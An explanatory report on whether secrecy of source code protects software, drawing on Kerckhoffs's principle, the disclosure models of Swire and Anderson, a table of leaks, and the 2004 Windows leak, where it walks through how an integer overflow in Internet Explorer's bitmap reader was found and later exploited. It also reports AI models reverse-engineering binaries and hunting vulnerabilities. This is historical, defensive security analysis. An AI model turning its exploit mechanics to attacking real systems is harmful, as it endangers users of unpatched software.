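# What Happens After Proprietary Source Code Leaks: Evidence on Secrecy as a Defence

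## Source code, secrecy and what a leak changes

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, from which developers build the version that runs. Most commercial software reaches its users only as a binary, the compiled program, which people can read only with effort. Keeping the source secret makes the product harder to copy. Many vendors also count secrecy as a defence against break-ins, because they expect attackers to struggle to find weak points in code they cannot read. Sometimes an intruder, an insider or the vendor's own packaging mistake exposes the source. Attackers' behaviour after such a leak is evidence of how much protection the secrecy had provided.

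### What compilation removes

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that refuses further login attempts after five failures:

```
/* Known problem: the count starts again if the user reconnects. */
int login_allowed(struct session *s) {
    return s->failed_attempts < MAX_ATTEMPTS;
}
```

A compiler turns this into machine instructions, which need none of the words. An analyst can run the resulting binary through a decompiler, a tool that works backwards from machine instructions to something like source code, and might get this:

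```
int sub_401A30(long a1) {
    return *(int *)(a1 + 24) < 5;
}
```

The binary no longer contains the names or the comment. Where the source had a session structure with labelled fields, the binary has only a number stored 24 bytes after some address. The comparison with 5 remains because the program could not work without it, and the flaw that the comment described remains too. Someone with only the binary can still discover that reconnecting resets the count, but must first work out that the number is a count. Both facts are clear from the first few lines of the source.

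*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same losses in general terms. Variable names, function names, comments and much of the information on data types often do not survive compilation. Loops and conditions turn into jumps, and the compiler's optimisations obscure the original code further. Many different source texts can produce the same binary, so no tool can recover the original with certainty (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Vendors often also "strip" a binary, deleting the table of function names used for debugging. In an example from *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on decompiling with language models, the function name deadlock_search becomes sub_FFB80.

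Reverse engineering means working out how a program behaves from its binary, without the source code. It used to be slow and require specialists. Language models are now good at guessing the names missing from the binary, though Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can produce clean, readable code that behaves slightly differently from the original binary.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring how much the source adds for someone who already has the binary and good tools. The researchers gave nine AI models two small programs that 48 human analysts had already reverse-engineered, and scored each write-up on seven points of understanding. They then repeated the test, but whenever a model asked for decompiled code, the tool returned the original source. The average score across all nine models rose by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the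 other. The three models that the researchers classed as frontier showed no significant gain, but this is weak evidence of no effect, since each model had only five runs per condition and two of the three already averaged six or more out of seven.

Working from the binary alone, three of the nine models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored within a point of the ten best humans. They took about eleven minutes per program, while those humans needed 75 minutes for one program and 47 for the other. Large programs are still harder to analyse this way. When Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries, the output exceeded a model's million-token context window in 2% to 39% of cases, depending on the group. Keeping source code secret therefore adds time and labour for an attacker, but much less than it used to, at least for small programs.

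### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, such as the resetting count in the login example. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability, such as a script that reconnects after every fourth guess to work through a long list of common passwords. Exploitation is the use of exploits against real victims, such as running that script against other people's accounts.

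A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the vendor has a fix. The term describes timing, so a zero-day may be serious or trivial. Remote code execution, the outcome that worries defenders most, means an attacker running a program of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

A leak can increase the number of reported vulnerabilities without increasing the number exploited. Researchers who read the newly public code may report a string of vulnerabilities that the vendor fixes before anyone is harmed. Or researchers may report nothing while one attacker secretly exploits a single flaw for a year. The usual public record of exploitation is the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities for which the US cybersecurity agency CISA has evidence of real attacks. Counts of newly published vulnerabilities are much easier to find, but they do not measure exploitation.

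Access to source code also doesn't reveal all its flaws immediately. Cherry (2004), in *Analyzing Source Code*, noted that Microsoft's developers had spent several months examining the source of Windows 2003 and still missed vulnerabilities. The security company eEye found one of them, in the system's ASN.1 libraries, without access to the source. AI agents have since taken over part of this work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents in vulnerability research that shares its short title with Kohli's paper, rates agents separately on finding flaws and on patching them. It concludes that by November 2026 they could do both in real software without human intervention. Defenders and attackers can therefore both examine newly public code quickly, although only the vendor can release the official fix.

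### Kerckhoffs's principle and what obscurity adds

The classic case against relying on secrecy comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883) set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use through a long campaign. The best known is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices. The key, the short piece of information that sets up the cipher for particular correspondents, stays secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that too many people have to carry a code dictionary, and that the enemy might capture one in any engagement, even if every clerk is honest.

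Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, should be considered public knowledge. Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people forget this requirement. It is important for leaks because leaking a secret does limited damage if its owner can replace it. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but also a deceptive advantage, which an army would be wrong to count on given the accidents of a long campaign.

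The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to software in the 1970s. Their principle of "open design", which Shostack + Friends Blog (2005) quotes, is that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. They added that keeping a widely distributed system secret is "simply not realistic".

All of this is advice to designers about what a system ought to withstand, and much commercial software does not meet that standard. It contains undiscovered flaws, and it is safe partly because nobody has found them. Protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system is built is usually called obscurity. Gene Spafford, who helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", later defended a limited version of the practice in *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre.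 Spafford argued that obscurity makes attackers do more work and, because they have to probe the system to learn about it, gives the defender a chance to notice them. But it cannot be the primary protection, because a defence that rests on a secret fails all at once when the secret gets out.

Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, argued similarly in a remark recorded in the wiki entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that designers should assume the enemy has the device, but may still keep it secret as one more hurdle. British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine, for instance, lost time because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. Ed Felten, another computer scientist, commented under Spafford's essay that it is possible to calculate the odds that an attacker will guess a random key, but not the odds that one will work out a hidden design. The value of obscurity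 therefore has to be judged from what has happened in practice.

### A leak as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, events outside the investigator's control change one condition and leave the others much the same, so a comparison can stand in for a laboratory trial. In a famous example from 1850s London, the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among households supplied by different water companies.

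A source code leak is something like a natural experiment, since no vendor would publish an operating system's code to test whether attacks increase. The leak changes who can read the source, but the program, its flaws and the machines running it stay the same. If secrecy was holding attackers back, exploitation should rise after a leak. If no rise appears, either the secrecy was worth little, attackers had other ways in, or the rise was too small to detect. The last possibility is a serious problem with so few cases.

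On 12 February 2004, parts of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 were discovered circulating on the internet, and analysts predicted a large increase in exploits. Advocates of open-source software had long derided Microsoft's secrecy as security through obscurity. The next day, *Source Code Leak Offers Novel Security Test* (Seltzer, 2004), a column in the trade publication eWeek, argued that these positions were inconsistent, because if secrecy had no security value, losing it could not make Windows less secure.

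Seltzer nonetheless expected little to happen. The code was several years old, and anyone still running those exact versions was already at risk from known flaws, so the danger lay in whatever code newer versions of Windows had inherited. Russ Cooper, who edited the NTBugtraq security mailing list, told Seltzer that people had already probed the binaries so heavily that searching 55,000 source files for something new would probably be unrewarding. Seltzer admitted that both men were guessing to some extent.

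The column's conclusion that closed source either is or is not more secure for being closed seems too strong. Secrecy could slow the discovery of flaws a little without changing the number of victims, or it could protect a new product that few people have examined but not an old one. Cooper's remark supports this, since finding no change after a leak of code that attackers had studied for years would be weak evidence about new code. Seltzer also mentioned that many institutions already held licences to read Windows source. The February 2004 leak ended the code's secrecy from the general public, but that secrecy may never have hindered some capable attackers.

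### What a leak can contain

A leak can contain four kinds of material that do harm in different ways, though news reports tend to call all of it "source code".

Design knowledge is information on how a system works. An attacker who has it must still find a vulnerability, write an exploit and reach a victim. It corresponds to the tables and devices that Kerckhoffs thought an army should be able to lose. Embedded secrets, which correspond to his keys, are passwords, keys and tokens stored in or beside the code. They grant access to whoever holds them, with no vulnerability needed. The remedy is rotation, which means replacing a key or password so that the old one stops working. Rotation is harder for some keys, such as those used in code signing. A vendor signs software with a cryptographic key so that computers can check who made it, and a thief with that key can pass off malicious software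 as the vendor's until computers stop trusting the key.

Flaw records are a vendor's internal notes on vulnerabilities it has not yet fixed or disclosed, and the comment in the login example is a very small one. They save an attacker from having to search for flaws, which often takes the most work. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding vulnerabilities makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is the sort of file a thief would most want. Attack tools, software built to break into systems, help an attacker even more because they are ready to use when they leak, so exploitation can begin the same day.

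It also matters who gets the material. In a public leak, anyone can download it, including criminals and researchers who report what they find, and the vendor can see exactly what was exposed. In a private theft, the thief doesn't publish the material, so fewer people can misuse it, but they can take their time. Spafford's essay describes this as the worse situation because an attacker who learns a secret without revealing it can keep using it until somebody notices. Outsiders may never connect a later attack with the theft, so an absence of reported exploitation is less reassuring after a private theft than after a public leak.

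The dates below are those of publication or, for the private thefts, of the owner's first announcement.

| Date | Owner | Material | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Microsoft | Parts of Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 source code | Yes |
| 2016–2017 | US National Security Agency | Attack tools, including Windows exploits | Yes |
| September 2020 | Microsoft | Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 source code | Yes |
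| 2020–2021 | Valve; Electronic Arts | Source code of games and game engines | Yes |
| October 2021 | Twitch | Source code of the streaming site, internal tools, payment records | Yes |
| February–March 2022 | Nvidia | Source code, staff credentials, code-signing certificates | In part |
| March 2022 | Samsung | Source code for Galaxy phones | Yes |
| March 2022 | Microsoft | Parts of the source code of Bing and Cortana | Yes |
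| August 2022 | LastPass | Source code and technical documents; later, backups of customers' password vaults | No |
| October 2025 | F5 | Source code and flaw records for its BIG-IP network products | No |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of the Claude Code programming tool | Yes, by accident |

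## Three views of the damage a leak does

People disagree about what a vendor loses when its source code leaks. Some think that keeping code secret provides little protection, so a leak does little damage. Others think that secrecy slows attackers down and that a leak removes this delay. A third group thinks the damage depends mainly on what else leaks with the code, such as passwords or lists of unfixed flaws.

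### Code secrecy protects little

At the end of 2020 Microsoft was investigating an intrusion by the group that had reached many organisations through tampered software from the vendor SolarWinds. The intruders had used one account to view code in a number of source code repositories. Microsoft (2020) told customers that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk". It explained that it practises "inner source", meaning that its employees can read one another's code much as anyone can read an open-source project. Secrecy is hard to rely on when so many people can read the code, so Microsoft assumes in its threat models, which set out what an attacker knows and can do, that attackers have the source. In March 2022, after the extortion group Lapsus$ had copied parts of its code, Microsoft repeated that it "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure".

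Microsoft also gives dozens of governments controlled access to parts of its source code through what it calls transparency centres, according to SC Media's *Microsoft doesn't treat its source code like a trade secret*. The same article quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Tait thought the source would make reverse engineering "a bit easier" and that this was probably why the intruders wanted it, but he pointed out that hackers already reverse-engineer Microsoft's products to look for bugs.

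Enderle (2004), in *MS Code Theft*, a column written just after that year's Windows leak, argued that attackers rarely need new flaws because they take the path of least resistance. When a vendor publishes a security bulletin, it discloses a flaw along with the fix, and building an attack from the bulletin is easier than searching for an unknown flaw, with or without the source. Enderle made an exception for organised criminal or terrorist groups that might patiently search the code for a flaw nobody else knew about.

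Microsoft had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers on both occasions. Its statements are also narrower than they sound, because a company can plan for attackers who have the code and still be somewhat safer if those attackers don't have it. Enderle recalled that Microsoft used to argue that distributing source code widely could cause security problems. Keeping the code closed doesn't prove that Microsoft still believes this, because vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The law professor Peter Swire separated the "security motive" from the "competitive motive" in a 2006 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises.

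### Secrecy costs attackers time

In October 2025, after a state-backed group stole source code and vulnerability information from F5, a maker of network equipment, CISA warned in an emergency directive that the code "could provide that threat actor with a technical advantage". The directive is quoted in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services. CISA explained that the thieves could study the code both without running it and as it ran, looking for logical flaws and zero-days, and then write exploits for particular targets. A logical flaw is a mistake in the rules a program follows, like the login counter that restarts when the user reconnects. The names and comments that compilation removes help most with flaws of this kind, because the analyst has to know what the programmer intended.

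FedRAMP gave cloud providers one week to patch or otherwise protect their F5 equipment. The short deadline shows that the US government took the theft seriously, but it does not measure how much the code was worth. CISA hedged its warning with "could", and the thieves also had F5's notes on vulnerabilities, which would have justified alarm even if they had stolen no source code.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, tried to work out in general when hiding something helps. He compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against a trespasser who has never walked the path, but stops working once trespassers survive it, remember where it is and tell their friends. The value of hiding therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they share what they learn.

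Software on sale to the public does badly on all of these counts. In Swire's example, a designer puts traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, each of which freezes the program for good. Someone with a single copy would be foolish to experiment, but someone with many can lose a few, find the open route and publish it. Surveillance is different, because people filmed by a hidden camera can come back many times without learning where it is. In the 2004 version of the model, the variable L is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted that the model ranks its factors only as high or low, without numbers.

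That version, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Advocates of open source assume that attackers learn little from disclosure, and that it improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people. Swire argued that secrecy is more useful than they admit wherever one of these assumptions fails. A leak tends to do little for defenders, so its effect depends mainly on what attackers learn from it. If they had already learned what they needed from the binary, the leak resembles Swire's public-domain case and changes little. If they learn something new from the source code,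 it resembles his military case and helps them.

Under the model, secrecy should also protect some products more than others. Anyone can buy a desktop program and attack a copy in private for as long as they like. Outsiders have no copy to practise on if a program runs only on its owner's servers, and the owner may notice their attempts. A source leak should therefore help attackers more with a server program than with a desktop one.

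In April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, moved its main product from an open-source to a proprietary licence, believing that secrecy would delay attackers. Its reason was that AI tools had made it much easier to scan public code for vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open-source code to "handing out the blueprint to a bank vault" and said that a hundred times more hackers were now studying the blueprint, according to Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*. FOSS Force (2026), a publication that covers free software, replied that this was security through obscurity, which had not worked well in the past and would not work in the age of AI. Pumfleet had already conceded that closing the code was "not a perfect solution". It protects a product even less if earlier versions were public, because attackers can keep the old code and look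 for flaws that remain in the new version.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives some support to each side of that exchange. The researchers gave an AI model the source code of open-source projects and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies then searched different files. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. This kind of search needs source files. But the researchers also reported that the model could reverse-engineer closed-source software, so withholding the source no longer stops such a tool from analysing it. They didn't run the same search on one program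 with and without its source, which would show how much secrecy still delays an attacker.

### The damage depends on what travels with the code

Cycode's *Why Microsoft’s Latest SolarWinds Admission Can’t Be Ignored* disputed Microsoft's claim that viewing code raised no risk. Cycode argued that developers commonly write passwords, keys and tokens directly into source code because they assume only insiders will see it. Cycode has a commercial interest in this point because it sells tools for protecting code, but the point is a good one. If developers are careless because they trust the code to stay secret, secrecy itself makes a leak more damaging.

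Microsoft's own findings support this. In its final account of the SolarWinds intrusion, Microsoft (2021) reported that the intruders' search terms suggested they were looking for secrets. In nearly all the repositories they entered, they opened only a few files found by searching. Microsoft bans secrets in code and enforces the ban with automated tools. After the intrusion, it checked the current and historical branches of the affected repositories and found no live production credentials. The historical branches are important because a password deleted from the current code remains in older versions.

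Lapsus$ used similar methods. In its March 2022 post playing down the loss of code, Microsoft said the group searched public repositories for exposed credentials that would get it into a company. Once inside, it searched the company's private repositories, chat channels and issue tracker for credentials that would give it more access.

Much of the disagreement between Microsoft and its critics disappears once we consider what the code contains. Microsoft could call a leak of its code harmless partly because it had spent years keeping secrets out of that code. Another company could lose a similar amount of code and find strangers logging in to its servers. Swire's model, like Kerckhoffs's principle, makes an exception for passwords and keys, which need to stay secret.

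This view does not settle how valuable code is when it contains no secrets. The SolarWinds intruders were apparently looking for credentials, but they also downloaded some component source code for Azure, Intune and Exchange, Microsoft's cloud, device-management and email products. The Azure code included security and identity components. The intruders presumably thought the code they took might be useful.

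### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

The value of clean code depends on whether reading it helps attackers more than defenders. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions reading the code helps both equally. He used reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how often software will fail after a given amount of testing.

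Suppose that each flaw in a program has its own rate, the chance that an hour of random testing will hit it. If flaw number *i* has rate Eᵢ, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the easy flaws early and remove them, and the flaws that remain are mostly those with rates below about 1/t. Adding up the rates of the remaining flaws gives the failure rate of the whole program:

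E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

The sum comes to about K/t because, in a large and well-tested program, the number of flaws with a rate near ε is roughly K/ε, so hard flaws outnumber easy ones. Each flaw contributes ε to the failure rate, so any narrow band of rates contributes K times its width. Testing has cleared the bands above 1/t, and the rest add up to K × 1/t. A lower K means the original code was better. Doubling the hours of testing only halves the failure rate, which fits the slow improvement that engineers see in practice.

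An attacker is in effect another tester, who hopes to find a flaw before anyone repairs it. Let λ be the factor by which the lack of source code slows a search. If secrecy slows everyone, the attacker works at 1/λ of the normal pace, but after t hours the defenders have done only t/λ hours' worth of testing. The attacker's rate of finding flaws is then (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is K/t, the same as when everyone has the source. The program contains more flaws, but each is harder to find, and the two effects cancel. If only the attacker lacks the source, the defenders test at full speed and the attacker's rate falls to K/(λt).

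Anderson did not apply the model to leaks, so the following example is this report's own, with round numbers for illustration. In it, testers have spent 1,000,000 hours on a program, an attacker spends 1,000 hours, and anyone working without the source is ten times slower. "Effective hours" are the hours the same work would take with the source.

| Situation | Effective testing hours | Effective attack hours | Flaws the attacker expects to find | If K = 100 |
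|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the source | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | K/1,000 | 0.1 |
| Secrecy slows testers and attacker alike | 100,000 | 100 | K/1,000 | 0.1 |
| The same program after a leak that helps only the attacker | 100,000 | 1,000 | K/100 | 1 |
| The vendor's testers always had the source | 1,000,000 | 100 | K/10,000 | 0.01 |
| The same program after a leak | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | K/1,000 | 0.1 |

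The leak makes the attacker ten times more productive in both cases. The vendor whose testers always had the source loses an advantage but is no worse off than an open-source project with the same amount of testing. The vendor whose testers worked without the source ends up ten times worse off than such a project, because nobody has yet done the thorough search that the source makes possible. To get back to K/1,000, it would need another 900,000 hours of testing with the source.

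Most vendors are somewhere between the two, since their staff can read the code and their customers can't. Anderson expected the customers' experience to dominate. A few dozen insiders might test a large product for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it without the source, and their testing soon outweighs the insiders', even if λ is as high as 100. Anderson was judging human testers, but a vendor can now run AI agents over its source for far more hours than its staff could manage, which would move it towards the safer case.

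Tenfold may also be too high. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson cited an estimate that λ, the factor by which a leak would make an attacker more productive, lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. λ has probably fallen since then, though nobody seems to have measured it for the discovery of flaws in large programs.

### Why a leak is not the same as open source

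In 2004 Enderle asked why, if open source is good, the accidental release of about 15% of the Windows code should be so damaging to Microsoft. Seltzer raised much the same objection the same week. A possible answer, based on Anderson's model, is that publishing code helps defenders only if they are free to read it and act on what they find.

After a leak, defenders mostly aren't as free to use the code as attackers are. The vendor still owns it, and copying or using it can infringe copyright or lead to a trade secret claim. Security companies and careful researchers therefore have good reason to avoid it, while criminals don't worry about the legal risk. Some researchers read leaked code anyway, but they can't publish a corrected version as they could with an open-source project. Anderson noted that the difference between open and closed systems can be legal as well as technical, since a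 law against reporting defects has much the same effect as a physical barrier.

Leaked code also has a different history from open-source code. An open-source project has had outside readers since its early versions, and programmers who expect strangers to read their work may write it more carefully, which in the model means a lower K. Leaked code comes from people who expected no such audience, and it reaches attackers all at once. The vendor can search for flaws itself, but it may not find the ones attackers find. Anderson gave the extreme case of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them, while a defender who spends a million hours has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding that particular flaw.

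A leak may attract more attackers as well as make each one faster. The design of the cryptographic processors that protect cash-machine PINs remained obscure for some 20 years. Manuals for some of them were online, but few people outside the payment industry took any interest, and that protected the processors more than any lack of information did. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

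Anderson cautioned that the result holds only if there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent of one another, testers come across them at random, and vendors repair them at once. Real vendors are slower. According to one study, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers also delay installing patches, and Anderson noted that most network attacks of the period used published flaws that already had patches. This supports Enderle's point about the path of least resistance. Anderson thought only data could show which of these departures from the ideal matter most, and hoped for studies of programs that exist in both open and closed versions, which is close to what a leak provides.

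### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to several questions of fact:

- How much faster can an attacker find flaws with the source than with the binary alone? Tait's "a bit easier" implies a λ not far above 1. CISA's warning makes sense only if it is larger.
- Do attackers need new flaws? If old flaws and stolen passwords already give them all the access they can use, faster discovery will barely change the number of victims.
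- Had the most dangerous attackers already learned what the code contains, through reverse engineering, licensed access or an earlier theft?
- Who reads leaked code on behalf of the defenders, and does the vendor repair flaws before attackers use them?
- Could outsiders already experiment on their own copy of the program? Swire's model predicts that a leak does more harm where they could not.
- Did the leak include embedded secrets or flaw records, and how quickly can the owner make them useless to a thief?

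## Do new exploits follow? The Windows leaks of 2004 and 2020

Windows source code has leaked on a large scale twice. In February 2004, someone published parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0. Within days a reader found a serious flaw in it, and criminals later exploited the flaw against ordinary people. In September 2020, someone published source code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. This leak was far larger, but nobody seems to have publicly traced a new flaw to it. Both leaks exposed related code from the same vendor, so comparing them may show what makes a leak dangerous.

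### A partner's copy of Windows

Microsoft confirmed on 12 February 2004 that parts of the two older systems' source code were on the internet (Krebs, 2004, *Microsoft Says Parts of Source Code Were Leaked*). The first copies had appeared on hacker websites a day earlier, according to *The Windows source code leak* (2004), a notice from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. An anonymous mailing-list poster, dotsecure (2004), unpacked the archive and got about 692 megabytes. Mook (2004), in *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft*, counted 30,915 files, well below the 55,000 that Russ Cooper had mentioned to Seltzer. Mook dated the code to 25 July 2000, which made it Windows 2000 Service Pack 1, the first bundle of fixes for that system.

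The code was a small part of Windows, and Microsoft said it was not enough to build a running copy. But *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (Cherry, 2004) pointed out that it included components of the web browser Internet Explorer 5.

The archive also contained a clue to its origin. The leaked files included a core dump, which is a copy of a program's memory that Linux can save when the program crashes. bladi (2004) pointed it out that same night in *Windows2000 who relase the code?*, posted to two security mailing lists. The dump came from a text editor that had crashed while somebody had a file of Windows security code open, and it still held the user's settings, which gave the organisation as Mainsoft. eWeek added that references to MainWin, Mainsoft's main product, appeared throughout the leaked files.

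Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner, had licensed the Windows source since 1994 and used it to build MainWin, which converts Windows applications to run on Unix. The core dump dated from August 2001, so this copy had been outside Microsoft for at least two and a half years before the public saw it. Jason Matusow, who ran Microsoft's source-sharing programme, told Galli (*Microsoft Code in Captivity*, 2004) that nobody had breached the company's own network. He also said that Microsoft had been sharing Windows source for 13 years and that "many eyes have looked at that code".

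### A flaw in how Internet Explorer 5 read pictures

Late on 14 February another anonymous poster, gta (2004), wrote to the Full Disclosure mailing list about a flaw in imgbmp.cxx, a file in the leaked code that Internet Explorer 5 used to read bitmap images. An attacker who got someone to view a specially made picture could run a program on that person's computer. The poster quoted the faulty lines and included a sample picture.

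The mistake was an integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space a program stores it in and the program carries on with a different number, often a negative one. Computers store most whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, which limits how large they can be. Eight bits, for example, can represent either the numbers from 0 to 255 ("unsigned") or those from −128 to 127 ("signed"). If a program stores 200 as an unsigned number and then reads the same bits as a signed one, it gets −56.

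A bitmap file starts with a header, and one field in the header gives the position at which the picture data begins. Internet Explorer skipped ahead to that position by reading the bytes in between into a scrap area of memory, up to 1,024 at a time. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
char scrap[1024];
int skip = picture_start - bytes_read;
if (skip > 1024) skip = 1024;
read_file(scrap, skip);
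```

The third line is a check meant to stop the browser from reading more than the scrap area can hold. But "int" makes skip a signed 32-bit number, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The header in gta's sample put the start of the picture at 4,008,636,142, which turned skip into roughly −286 million. That is less than 1,024, so the check had no effect. The reading function then treated the same bits as a huge positive length and copied the file's contents far past the end of the scrap area.

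Just beyond such an area, programs keep the address of the instruction to run when the current task finishes. gta had filled the sample with one recognisable number, repeated throughout, and the browser tried to jump to that number as if it were an address. A real attacker would instead supply the address of their own instructions.

This mistake was easy to spot in the source because the word "int" and the failed check are a few lines apart. In the binary, the main visible sign is which of two similar comparison instructions the compiler chose. The leaked code dated from July 2000, so anyone could have examined the flaw in the binary for more than three years, but someone published it within about two days of getting the source. The leak also brought many new readers to the code, which may have mattered as much as its readability, but both are effects of the leak. Cooper was wrong to predict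 that searching the files would probably be unrewarding.

On 16 February Thor Larholm, a researcher at the security company PivX, confirmed the flaw in a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list. Larholm (2004) reported that the sample picture crashed three versions of Internet Explorer 5.01 on Windows 2000. On the one version Microsoft still supported, it crashed the whole system.

### Microsoft already knew

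Microsoft replied the same day, saying it had found the flaw internally and fixed it in Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1, according to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* (2004). The company told BetaNews that this version came out on 30 August 2002 (*First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code*). It also said that the leak gave attackers "limited incremental ability" to find new flaws, since they already had sophisticated tools.

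This reply was less reassuring than Microsoft probably intended, because for more than 17 months the company had left a flaw it knew about in browser versions it still supported. A spokesperson told IT World Canada that Microsoft was working on a patch for the older versions and looking into why it had not fixed them before.

Many people still used those versions, although upgrading to the fixed browser was free. IT World Canada cited the tracking company WebSideStory, which found that 17% of internet users had some version of Internet Explorer 5 on their computers on 16 February. BetaNews cited a figure of over 25% from another company, OneStat.com.

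Microsoft patched the older versions on 30 July 2004, five and a half months after gta's message. Its bulletin (Microsoft, 2004) rated the flaw critical and showed that the original release of Internet Explorer 6 had it too, although gta had thought version 6 was safe. Support for the version that Larholm had crashed ended on 30 June, but Microsoft patched it anyway, explaining that most of the work was complete by then.

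The bitmap flaw did not affect the newest browser, so the leak harmed people who had stayed on an older one. Seltzer had expected the opposite, that any danger would lie in old code that newer versions of Windows had inherited.

### Attacks on real users

The bitmap flaw did lead to an attack. On 14 May 2004, while the flaw was still unpatched, Kaspersky's *Beware! BMP files may contain a new virus* (2004) reported that someone had sent a mass e-mail containing only a picture with a random file name. The picture was a Trojan, a malicious program that passes for something harmless, which Kaspersky named Agent. Opening it in Internet Explorer 5.0 or 5.5 downloaded a second program, Throd, which collected e-mail addresses and let its controller copy data from the computer or send spam through it. Kaspersky called the flaw "a direct result" of the source code leak.

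Microsoft independently confirmed in its July bulletin that it had received reports of attackers exploiting the flaw. The evidence therefore links a named file in the leak to a published flaw and then to attacks on the public, and it is clearer than for most leaks of product code.

The attack seems to have been small. *Trojan-Downloader.Win32.BMPAgent.a is a year old*, published a year later on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, said that Agent "never became really widespread", largely because Microsoft had patched the flaw. Agent's restriction to the Russian version of Windows 2000 seems a better explanation, because the Trojan had eleven weeks to spread before the patch arrived. Securelist put the patch three months after the flaw's discovery, but Microsoft's bulletin shows that it took five and a half months.

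Kaspersky's review of the year, *Malware Trends in 2004* (2004), named the worms Mydoom and Sasser as the most damaging and mentioned neither the source code leak nor Agent. The day after Microsoft confirmed the leak, Eugene Kaspersky had called it "a historic event in computer virology". He predicted that some viruses would attack unpatched flaws and that others would hide inside Windows, where antivirus software could hardly detect them. Agent fits the first prediction on a modest scale, but the review describes nothing like the second.

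Attackers also had many other options that year. The Register's *Windows source code exploit released* called gta's exploit notable mainly for how its author found it. In the same few days, researchers built an exploit for the ASN.1 flaw eEye had found, which Microsoft had just patched. The patch led to an exploit about as quickly as the leak did, much as Enderle argued.

### Other flaws from leaked Windows code

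Security researchers soon claimed that the bitmap flaw was not the only one. In March 2004, *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit* (Fisher, 2004) reported that attackers had found several more and were keeping them for their own use. Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense said he knew of vulnerabilities that had been discovered because of the leak. Larholm said that a few had already become public and that most of the rest would end up in "private weapon arsenals".

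Neither man named a flaw. Both worked for companies that sold protection against this sort of threat, though they also watched the forums where attackers talked. Their claims are plausible but impossible to check. Fear of legal trouble helps to explain why so little came out. Fisher reported that it kept many legitimate researchers away after Microsoft declared that downloading or using the code was illegal. Malicious readers also kept quiet because, according to Larholm, they knew that Microsoft was pursuing anyone who claimed to have a copy.

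One way to find out how much the leak had to offer is to go back to the code with later knowledge. Twinkle (2026), in *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, did this in May 2026. Twinkle is an AI agent that works for the security researcher Matt Suiche. It searched parts of the Windows 2000 source from the 2004 leak and compared what it found with the public record of vulnerabilities. Out of 45 candidate findings it confirmed eleven. Four matched flaws that Microsoft had since patched:

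| Patched | Part of Windows | What the leaked code contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Service for managing network devices | No upper limit on the length of an identifier in incoming messages |
| 2013 | Support for old DOS programs | A table position taken from the user's memory without a check |
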